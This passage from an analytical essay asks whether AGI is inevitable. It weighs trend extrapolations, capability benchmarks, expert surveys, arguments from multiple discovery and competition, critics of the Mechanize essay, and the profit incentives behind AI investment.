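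Ceilings are also hard to estimate before a curve has clearly begun to flatten, as Modis's own work shows. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and gave a notional estimate that the share of people using it would level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini note that the figure in the United States is now about 92%. This was an easy case because a share of a population can't exceed 100%, and nobody knows of a similar limit for technology as a whole.

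Modis has also tested the exponential trend against later events. The original data were 28 milestones, which he describes as breaks in historical perspective. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reports that the exponential trend implied five more milestones by the time of writing, but nobody had observed any. Modis calculates that an exponential trend would have put more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. His S-curve puts the next two at around 2033 and 2078.

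This is a problem for anyone who relies on the milestones, but I don't expect it to persuade a determined believer, who could say that the arrival of capable AI systems is a milestone Modis failed to count.

Kurzweil replies to Modis that they disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. In a sense he is right, since Fisher and Severini class Modis as a "weak" sceptic, one who shares Kurzweil's belief that technology can be forecast by fitting curves to very long stretches of history but prefers a different curve. "Strong" sceptics reject such forecasts or give them little weight. Fisher and Severini's examples include the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years. A strong sceptic therefore has no grounds for calling AGI inevitable or for ruling it out.

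### What keeps the curve rising

A smooth exponential can hide a large increase in the effort needed to produce it. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020) measured that effort in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Between 1971 and 2014, as *Machines of Loving Grace* reports, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, doubling roughly every two years. Over the same period, the research effort needed to sustain that rate of growth rose 18-fold, doubling about every ten years.

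They found a similar pattern across the American economy. Research productivity, measured as economic growth per unit of research, is less than one-fortieth of what it was in the 1930s. To keep income per person growing at a constant rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses a general equation for this kind of growth,

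dA/dt = kA^r,

where A is the level of technology. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. If r is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a definite date. Economists call the exponential case a "knife-edge", because the slightest change in r turns it into something else. Kurzweil's model puts r at exactly 1 when spending is constant. The results of Bloom and colleagues suggest that, with constant effort, r is less than 1, and that technology has grown exponentially only because societies kept putting more people and money into research.

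The world's population once behaved as if r were greater than 1. In 1960, researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of population growth, which implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. They were joking, and knew the trend would end. Annual growth peaked at 2.2% in 1963 and had fallen to 0.9% by 2023, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

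The best reply to Bloom and colleagues is that AI could supply the research effort. If computers did the work of scientists, the effort could grow as fast as computing power, and r might rise above 1. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the extreme case in 1965. A machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He had earlier thought such an explosion was likely by 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. AI that automates part of research could speed up progress before then, but Good's explosion can't start until somebody builds a machine that can replace human researchers.

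The history of human speed shows that a succession of S-curves can end. Steam trains overtook horses, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets followed, so the highest speed anyone had reached rose exponentially through the nineteenth century and well into the twentieth. On 26 May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 travelled at 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, and for more than fifty years nobody went faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* attributes this to the enormous cost, which hardly anyone but a large state could pay, and the lack of any breakthrough that made high speeds easier to reach. Kurzweil instead told Lanier that transport levelled off because communication technology now meets many of the needs that used to require travel, so there is little pressure to find a new method.

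In both explanations, the next S-curve depends on whether somebody wants it enough to pay for it. Kurzweil's model also depends on spending. If N, the spending on computation, falls to zero, then dW/dt, the rate at which knowledge grows, is also zero. A decision to stop would change one of the inputs to the law of accelerating returns, so the law can't show that such a decision would fail. Perhaps N will never fall to zero, because computing is too profitable and rivals are too afraid of each other, but that is a claim about companies and states, and the curve gives no independent support for it.

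### Trends in AI itself

Kurzweil's best data are about hardware. More recent forecasters have tried to measure something closer to intelligence.

The best-known example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He tracked "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. In his view, OpenAI's language models had advanced from the level of a preschool child to that of a clever high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argued that a similar increase in effective compute over the next four years should produce another jump of the same size, making AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

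Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that effective compute will keep growing at the same rate, and that the same increase in compute will keep producing the same increase in ability. The comparison with schoolchildren makes the second assumption look safer than it is, because language models are much better than any child at some things and worse at others. He was more careful about the first. He tied his forecast to a particular decade of very heavy investment, and expected progress to slow in the 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then, because companies could not keep multiplying their spending at the same pace.

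METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has a more direct measure. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes on half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

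The choice between those two rates makes a large difference to forecasts. Going from 16 hours to 160 hours, about a month of work, requires 3.3 doublings, which would take about ten months at the faster rate and nearly two years at the slower one. The measurements have also become less certain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that were unreliable with its current tasks. A model that succeeds half the time on well-defined software tasks may also be much less useful in a job where the goals are vague and mistakes have serious consequences.

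Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), about 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since risen by about 15 points a year. These figures show no sign that progress has begun to level off.

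Progress since 2024 looks like a straight line on Epoch's index and an exponential on METR's measure, though both cover roughly the same models. Whether AI is improving "exponentially" therefore depends partly on the units. No score on either scale marks the point at which a system counts as AGI, and Epoch's scores change slightly from one edition of its tables to the next.

A straight-line trend may also depend on inputs that are growing exponentially. *Machines of Loving Grace* cites a 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasília, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding, oil exploration, chess and Go. If general AI works similarly, progress could stay steady as long as companies keep multiplying their computing power, and slow when they can't.

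These trends are good evidence that AI will keep improving for some time if companies are free to train new models and can pay for it. But every model on METR's and Epoch's graphs was trained while governments allowed it, so the graphs provide no evidence about what would happen under a ban.

### What the experts expect

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and used surveys of experts to estimate when AI would reach human level. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the most influential of these surveys in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were about 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

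Only 31% of the people Müller and Bostrom approached replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the two had run. Müller and Bostrom themselves pointed out that people who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer questions about it. Fisher and Severini suspect that many respondents had absorbed the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil, so that Bostrom revived the old trend argument with the appearance of scientific support. This is plausible, but Fisher and Severini offer no direct evidence of what the respondents had read or why they answered as they did.

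*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger and broader survey by the research group AI Impacts, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Taken together, the respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. This threshold is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, but the date is similar, which suggests that the earlier result was not due entirely to the choice of conferences. But most of the researchers invited did not reply, so those who did may still have been unusually interested in the subject.

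The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet the respondents put the 50% date for occupations at 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. If the wording of a question can change the answer that much, the respondents probably did not have a settled view.

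Respondents to both surveys were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Their answers are therefore conditional, much like Chalmers's conclusion that there will be AI "absent defeaters". A 90% chance of AGI by 2075 means a 90% chance if there is no major disruption, and a worldwide ban on the research would presumably be one.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI and compares their answers with those of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May that year. It defined AGI as a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100.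 Assuming AGI would arrive by then, the median expert forecast 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast 2047.

Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the probability of AGI by 2050 at about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the forecast sound more confident than it was. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the true chance may be higher.

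Even an accurate forecast includes a guess about what people will decide, and two people can give the same figure while disagreeing about whether that decision matters. Imagine two members of the panel who both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will agree on a worldwide ban. She is sure that a ban would work, and equally sure that AGI will arrive without one. Her forecast is

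0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Ben also thinks there is a 20% chance of a ban, but he believes that it would make no difference, and that the chance of AGI is 80% either way:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Anna believes that humanity could choose not to build AGI but probably will build it. Ben believes that governments cannot change the outcome by banning AGI. Both would give the same answer to the survey. Telling them apart would require asking how likely AGI is if the world's governments ban it and seriously try to enforce the ban.

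## The argument that technologies are discovered rather than chosen

Anyone who believes, as Ben does, that a worldwide ban would make no difference has to explain why. One possible explanation is that people have never really chosen which technologies to develop. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the entire economy.

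Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who is free to pick a destination. In their view, a government ban can delay a technology but not prevent it, just as a barrier in the stream only holds up the water for a while. Whatever we decide now, they expect people to develop much the same technologies, "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way".

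They apply this argument to full automation, in which AI and robots replace human workers in virtually every job. They think our only real choice is whether to hasten it or let others do so. AI that could do virtually every job would count as AGI under most definitions, so if full automation is inevitable, AGI is too.

### The discovery argument

The historical part of their case runs as follows.

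1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, which limits what people can develop and when.
2. Once the prerequisites for a technology exist, somebody soon develops it, and often several people do so independently.
3. Isolated societies that face similar problems arrive at the same basic technologies.
4. Therefore, physical constraints and economic incentives largely settle which technologies people develop, and human choices make little difference.

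The first premise is true, but it only implies that some technologies can't be built before others. People couldn't build telescopes before they could grind lenses, or electric lights before they could generate electricity, but being able to grind lenses didn't guarantee that they would build a telescope. The argument therefore depends on the second and third premises, which Barnett and colleagues support with historical cases.

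In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the way the world still smelts aluminium, by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing an electric current through it. In Germany, Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for an almost identical design.

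Their example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. The example is meant to show how quickly people take the next step once they can, though it is not a case of multiple discovery.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

The evidence for the second premise is much older than the Mechanize essay. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, drawn from histories of science and engineering mostly covering the last few centuries. They left out doubtful cases such as the circulation of the blood, where the claimants had made very different contributions. Their list includes oxygen, calculus, natural selection, and sunspots, which four astronomers discovered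 in 1611.

Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor. But they thought that people cannot know in advance what the next inventions will be, which makes it hard to predict AGI from their list. We would have to know beforehand what the preconditions of AGI are and whether we have met them.

Some discoveries on the list were repeated only decades or centuries later. Three botanists rediscovered Mendel's results on heredity in 1900, 35 years after he reported them. The list also credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart. Such a case may show that a discovery doesn't need one particular genius, but it hardly shows that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites exist.

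The number of multiples also depends on how precisely we describe each invention. The entry for aluminium lists Hall, Héroult and also Cowles, whose process dates from 1885. The entry for the "flying machine" lists the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley and unspecified others, whose machines differed a great deal. If the description is broad enough, almost any two inventors will have invented the same thing, and "AGI" is a very broad description. Several groups might well independently build AGI systems that differ in ways people care about, such as how safe they are and who controls them.

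Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", which several people make independently, even those that look like "singletons", which only one person makes. One of his examples, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, yet other scientists made them again.

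Singletons are only weak evidence against this hypothesis. Once a result is widely known, nobody has a reason to discover it again, so a rival who was a month behind may leave no record of the work. But this also makes the hypothesis hard to test, because multiples support it while singletons count only weakly against it.

### What the counts can show

A list of multiples can't tell us how many possible discoveries nobody made. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 discoveries are possible in some period, and that people make them independently and at random. If each has m discoverers on average, the chance that nobody makes a particular discovery is

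e^(−m),

and the chance that exactly one person makes it is m × e^(−m).

If m is 1, about 368 of the 1,000 possible discoveries have no discoverer, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. A historian could then compile a longer list of multiples than the one from 1922. About 42% of the discoveries on record would be multiples, even though people would have missed more than a third of the possible discoveries.

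Merton's view that multiples are the dominant pattern suggests a higher average. If half of all known discoveries were multiples, m would be about 1.26, and people would have missed about 28% of the possible discoveries. If m were 3, they would have missed only 5%. Some of these would presumably be made later. m also varies between discoveries, and a prize as large as AGI attracts far more people than most scientific problems do. The history of multiples is therefore good evidence that AGI is inevitable in the individual sense, provided it is feasible and people keep looking for it.

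But m depends on how many people are trying, and a ban is meant to reduce that number. Lowering m from 3 to 0.3 would raise the chance that nobody succeeds in the period from 5% to 74%. We can't infer from the historical counts whether a ban would lower m that much, because the counts come from fields in which people were mostly free to do the research.

### What the inventors had in common

In a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) named two conditions that make discoveries virtually inevitable. The necessary knowledge and tools must accumulate, and an appreciable number of investigators must focus on the problem. They may focus on it because society needs a solution, because earlier research has raised the question, or both.

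Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's 1961 paper on how common multiples are, but they write as though the first condition were nearly enough, with technologies emerging "almost spontaneously" once the prerequisites exist. They would probably reply that economic incentives make people focus on any problem worth solving. That may be true, but then the discovery argument depends on the argument from profit to explain why anybody would build AGI once the prerequisites make it possible.

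Merton was careful about the word "inevitable". He noted that we usually know which scientists solved a problem, but not how many others worked on it and failed. We therefore don't know how many people have to work on a given kind of problem to make a solution likely. Merton thought that if funders supported only one team, or very few, to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable, at least during a given interval". He worried that funders would make discoveries less likely by accident, but a government that wanted to prevent a discovery could limit the number of teams deliberately.

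Merton also stressed that scientists who have never met may be responding to much the same social and intellectual forces. Bell and Gray, for example, had both been looking for ways to send several telegraph messages down one wire. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes a larger example that Merton studied, from the seventeenth century. Sailors had no reliable way to find their longitude, which led scientists, including Newton, to study the motion of the moon. Fewer people would have worked on the problem if sailors hadn't needed a solution, but Newton also could not have produced his lunar theory without the physics he had already worked out.

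So multiple discovery shows that no single inventor was necessary, but the inventors' shared aims, funding and education may have been, and a society might have been able to change those.

These cases are impressive because the inventors worked separately. Hall and Héroult did not know about each other's work, so they could hardly have agreed not to develop a way of producing aluminium. But because the cases only show what happens when nobody coordinates, they don't establish inevitability in the collective sense, which concerns what would happen if everyone coordinated.

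### Aztecs and Spaniards

The third premise is based on societies that had no contact, so shared science cannot explain their similarities. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spaniards had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated fields, street grids, a concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, officials who collected taxes, and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, which evolved independently but both have a cornea, lens, iris and retina.

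The essay also lists the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations developed. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's long reply, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a raised road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. Some historians think this was because Mesoamerica had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He concludes that either civilizations can choose which technologies to prioritize, or they don't always invent the best one.

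Other technologies appeared and then vanished. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years.

A defender of the essay could answer that Mexico uses wheels today. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, because any missing technology might still appear one day. He also notes that a society can adopt a technology it would never have invented. A deadline would make the claim testable, as with Borretti's "n-inevitable". But a deadline that allowed for the Aztecs' wheels would be thousands of years long, so it couldn't help us judge whether AGI is coming this century.

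The comparison also has a very small sample. Societies borrow a great deal from their neighbours. Spain, for example, did not invent zero, which reached Europe from India through the Arab world. Comparing the Aztecs with the Spaniards therefore means comparing the Americas with Europe, Asia and Africa. A writer can also easily pick out the similarities and leave out the differences, such as the ocean-going ships that only the Spaniards had.

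Farming and writing did arise independently in several places, probably partly because they are useful. But the third premise supports only a loose tendency for societies to converge over very long periods, which is much weaker than the claim that they develop the same technologies in the same order.

### Changing the order

Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, coined "technocalvinism" for the view that technological development is beyond human control and that nobody is therefore to blame for accelerating it. The name refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who damned. Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones, but argues that people with a given level of technology can decide what to develop next. For instance, nobody has to build better tools for cyberattacks before building better defences. Deliberately developing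 a protective or less harmful technology before a dangerous one is called differential technological development.

His main example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels, but people worried about the climate invested in it anyway, with the help of subsidies, until it could. He also cites the Apollo programme, in which the United States government paid for technology that ordinary economic incentives might not have produced for decades.

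Drago makes the same point about AI. Google published its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although this was not the most profitable choice. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who did not expect a return. It later released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed. Drago thinks these decisions brought AGI decades closer.

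They also make the GPT-4 example look less inevitable. The computing power was available around 2020 because companies had spent years making and buying the chips, and OpenAI was there to use it because donors had funded the lab. The two-year gap measures how fast one well-funded company moved after many other people had made their choices.

These examples are strong evidence that people can change the order and timing of technologies, unless "roughly" covers differences of several decades. But in each example, somebody made a technology arrive sooner. One government or company can do that alone, whereas preventing a technology requires everyone who could develop it to hold back. And if a few decisions brought AGI decades closer, without them it would presumably still arrive, but decades later. Drago wants people to build AI that helps workers before others build AI that replaces them, though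 he admits he cannot guarantee success. He doesn't argue that people can prevent advanced AI altogether.

Drago also objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim partway through. They start with technology in general, but when they discuss restricted technologies such as nuclear power and human cloning, they say only that prevention fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago replies that this, too, is unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people gave up lacked decisive advantages. This is a serious problem for their reading of history, but less so for their prediction about AI, because they have said in advance that AI would offer such advantages. If governments kept everyone from building AGI for a century after it became feasible, the prediction would have failed.

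Drago is less convincing when he says that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. He notes that Mechanize is recruiting engineers, and that Marx wrote a pamphlet to stir up a revolution he regarded as a law of history. But people can consistently work to hasten something they believe is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten full automation, and they want it sooner because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

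### A partial determinist's objection

Technological determinists claim that technology shapes society and that it develops by its own logic. A person can accept the first claim without accepting much of the second. Keller, who wrote *Water Above the Ocean* in reply to the Mechanize essay, comes close to this position.

Keller believes that we can predict much about a society from how it produces things. Growing rice requires irrigation, which a large group has to fund and coordinate, while wheat is better suited to family farms. Farming with ploughs rewards physical strength more than farming with hoes does, and Keller thinks ploughing has led to more patriarchal societies. These effects don't imply that people could not have chosen a different crop or tool, but they do make the choice more important.

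Keller then takes the metaphor of the stream literally. Water runs downhill, but not all of it is at the bottom of the ocean. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for over a million years. Likewise, the Amish still exist and Thailand still has a king, despite the incentives of modern life.

Even when an event is inevitable, how it happens can matter. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, even if AGI is certain to come, people who speed it up leave everyone else less time to prepare. Keller holds them responsible for that and does not accept that they are "innocent agents of gravity".

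This objection works well against the idea that inevitability excuses whoever acts on it, but it does less to show that people could avoid AGI. The Amish do without many modern technologies, but they have not stopped anyone else from inventing them. AGI would exist as soon as one group built it, so preventing it would require every group to refrain, and Keller doesn't claim that this is possible. Keller thinks that we can influence technological development but not stop it, and does not want the United States to halt its AI progress unilaterally.

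### Small events and long trends

Another critic of the essay argues that a few people and moments have an outsized influence on history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Social context can matter just as much. Movable type existed in China centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there than it later had in Europe because printers needed thousands of characters. The critic argues that if enough accidents like these accumulate, the histories of different societies should diverge rather than converge.

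Petrov's decision could have affected whether anyone builds AGI. But a nuclear war is one of Chalmers's defeaters, and people who call AGI inevitable usually mean to set such disasters aside. History can also be sensitive to some events and not to others. If Bell's lawyer had stayed at home on 14 February 1876, a different man might have become famous for the telephone, but we would still have telephones. To apply the argument to AGI, we would need a reason to think that its invention depends on a few people, as the response to the false alarm did. That seems unlikely with several companies working on it. The example of printing is more relevant, because it shows that the same invention can have very different effects in different places.

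A second critic accepts that automation is inevitable and disputes only what follows from it. The critic argues that people have to produce things to live, so over time they replace each method with a better one. Clay tablets, calligraphy and movable type all preserved language, and digital text has now overtaken them. In this view, people can't choose whether to automate work, only who owns the machines and who benefits. That is a useful reply to anyone who thinks inevitability leaves nothing to decide. But the examples given for inevitability are all technologies that succeeded, and a need doesn't guarantee that anyone will meet it. The critic also doesn't explain why people could control the ownership of a powerful technology but not its development, when both would require governments to overrule people with a great deal to gain.

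### Competition as the driving force

Useful technologies tend to spread in the long run, even when some people reject them, and the discovery argument doesn't fully explain why. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who published a typology of technological determinism in 2015, proposed an explanation based on military and economic competition.

Competition can spread a technology even if every society is free to reject it. Suppose ten neighbouring kingdoms learn how to make a better weapon and nine reject it. The tenth adopts it and conquers the others. Two centuries later, a historian who finds the weapon everywhere may conclude that it was bound to spread, although nine of the ten kingdoms rejected it. Economic competition can have the same effect more slowly, if societies that reject a productive technology become poorer and weaker than those that adopt it.

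This explains several of the cases better than discovery does. Mexico has carts today because Spain conquered it, and the Aztecs may not have been close to building one. The mechanism also explains why the Amish have survived. Keller remarks that in a feudal age, stronger societies would have conquered less efficient ones. The Amish don't need an army because they live in a state that protects them from anyone who might want their land.

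Competition therefore forces people to adopt a technology only when nothing restrains their rivals. If the ten kingdoms had agreed to reject the weapon, and could have caught and stopped any that broke the agreement, the weapon would not have spread, however many of their inventors had independently thought of it.

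## The argument from profit and productivity

Merton pointed out that discoveries become likely only when enough people work on the problem. The most obvious reason to expect people to keep working on AGI is money, and Barnett and colleagues base their case for full automation on this incentive.

1. A machine could in principle do any task that a person does.
2. A machine that replaces a worker will eventually beat a tool that assists one, because a factory can make any number of machines, while every tool needs a worker to use it.
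3. Companies and countries that adopt such machines will outgrow those that don't.
4. Therefore, somebody will build them.

The first premise is close to the claim that AGI is possible, and the others are about costs and growth. The conclusion also assumes that nobody will stop the people who stand to gain.

### A vacuum cleaner and a robot

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the second premise with two ways of cleaning rooms. A company could give a human cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm for picking up rubbish, or it could build a humanoid robot that does the whole job alone. The first approach still requires a person in every room, while the second would let the company clean a thousand rooms at once by making a thousand robots. They accept that AI will mostly assist workers at first, while its abilities are limited, but they expect AI that replaces workers to prevail in the long run.

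Whether anyone buys the robots depends on their cost. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms in that time, or four with a good vacuum. The vacuum cuts the labour cost from $10 a room to $5. If the robot costs $8 a room, nobody will want a thousand of them, and a better vacuum would make human cleaning even cheaper. But machines often get cheaper as factories make more of them, and wages tend to rise as an economy grows, so the long-run prediction is reasonable for cleaning.

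The argument is stronger for jobs that are already mostly automated. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report, and an AI tool can do nine of those hours of work at almost no cost. The analyst can now write ten reports in the time one used to take. Making the tool better at those nine hours of work won't raise output further, because each report still needs an hour of the analyst's time. Automating that last hour would remove the limit. An employer may therefore gain more from automating the last part of a job than any earlier part, unless customers want a person to do it, as they might with a judge or a nurse.

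Specialised machines could take over a great deal of work without any of them being an AGI. A hotel that wants clean rooms, for example, doesn't need a robot that can also prepare tax returns. The best economic reason to build a general system is that many occupations employ too few people to repay the cost of developing a machine for each. A general system would spread one development cost over all of them. This argument holds only if a general system costs less than the specialised machines it replaces, and we can't tell from the hotel example whether it does.

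### How large the incentive is

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had to publish its accounts before first selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter, but had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026).

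OpenAI's finances are less certain because it has not yet listed its shares. It gives its "annualized revenue", which projects recent sales over a full year. In September 2026, media reports put this at about $70 billion. *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that the Financial Times then saw investor documents putting it close to $50 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has since said publicly that the figure was close to $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say it was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

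Anthropic's equivalent figure was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*, which cites the company's filing. That is far higher than OpenAI's figure, but the two may not count the same things. An unnamed source told CNBC that the higher estimate for OpenAI included gross revenue from its partnerships, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic.

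Both companies hope for much more. Anthropic told investors that the world's knowledge work was worth over $40 trillion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. The figure is not a sales forecast, but 1% of it would be $400 billion a year, about five times Anthropic's annualized revenue in October.

Large technology companies are spending even more than the developers earn. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments in the first nine months of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier and largely because of AI, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). This was $14 billion more than the cash their businesses generated. The four besides Oracle could spend up to $740 billion over the whole year, according to a Financial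 Times count cited in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion, and its chief executive has indicated that spending will rise substantially in 2027, according to Portfolio.hu's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026).

These sums show that companies will spend heavily on AI, but not how much anyone would spend on AGI specifically. The same data centres run chatbots, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and would be useful to their owners even if AGI were never built.

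### Returns and slow adoption

AI developers' revenue depends on customers who will keep paying only if they expect AI to earn or save them money. Many of these customers expect to wait years for a payoff, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). But in a survey of 180 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, none planned to cut their AI budgets.

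Slow returns are weaker evidence against the third premise than they may seem. If every company in an industry cuts costs with the same tool, competition may force them all to lower prices. Customers would then be better off, and the economy more productive, without any company earning more. A company that refused to use the tool could still go out of business.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect slow returns. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which requires people and organisations to change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric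 power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Anthropic's growth shows that companies can start paying for AI very quickly, but paying for a tool is only the first stage of adoption. Much of the growth comes from software, where programmers can often test the result within minutes. Many buyers expect a long wait, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well.

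Barnett and colleagues could reply that the comparison with electricity applies to tools, not to machines that replace workers. An electric motor couldn't do a factory worker's job, so owners had to reorganise the factory to benefit from it. A machine that did everything a worker does could take the worker's place in the existing organisation. That would remove one cause of delay, though employers would still need to trust the machines, and someone would have to be responsible for their mistakes.

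Companies may build AGI quickly even if adoption is slow, because it would take only one laboratory to build it, even if hardly any business used the system for another twenty years. Slow adoption matters mainly because it delays the profits, which makes them worth much less to anyone deciding whether to fund the research. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year would pay at most about $57 billion today for $1 trillion in thirty years, but about $386 billion for the same sum in ten.

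### Profits before AGI

Developers already earn large sums from systems that fall short of replacing workers in virtually every job. According to Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude in one year would typically spend about $900 the next. Anthropic told investors that its near-term opportunity was making knowledge workers more productive, which sounds more like a tool for workers than a replacement for them.

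A company might do very well by selling better and better assistants, which weakens the claim that profit requires AGI. But those sales also address the problem that AGI may be too far off to attract investors. If each model earns enough to pay for a more capable one, nobody has to wait thirty years for a return. A company could reach AGI through a series of investments that each made sense without it.

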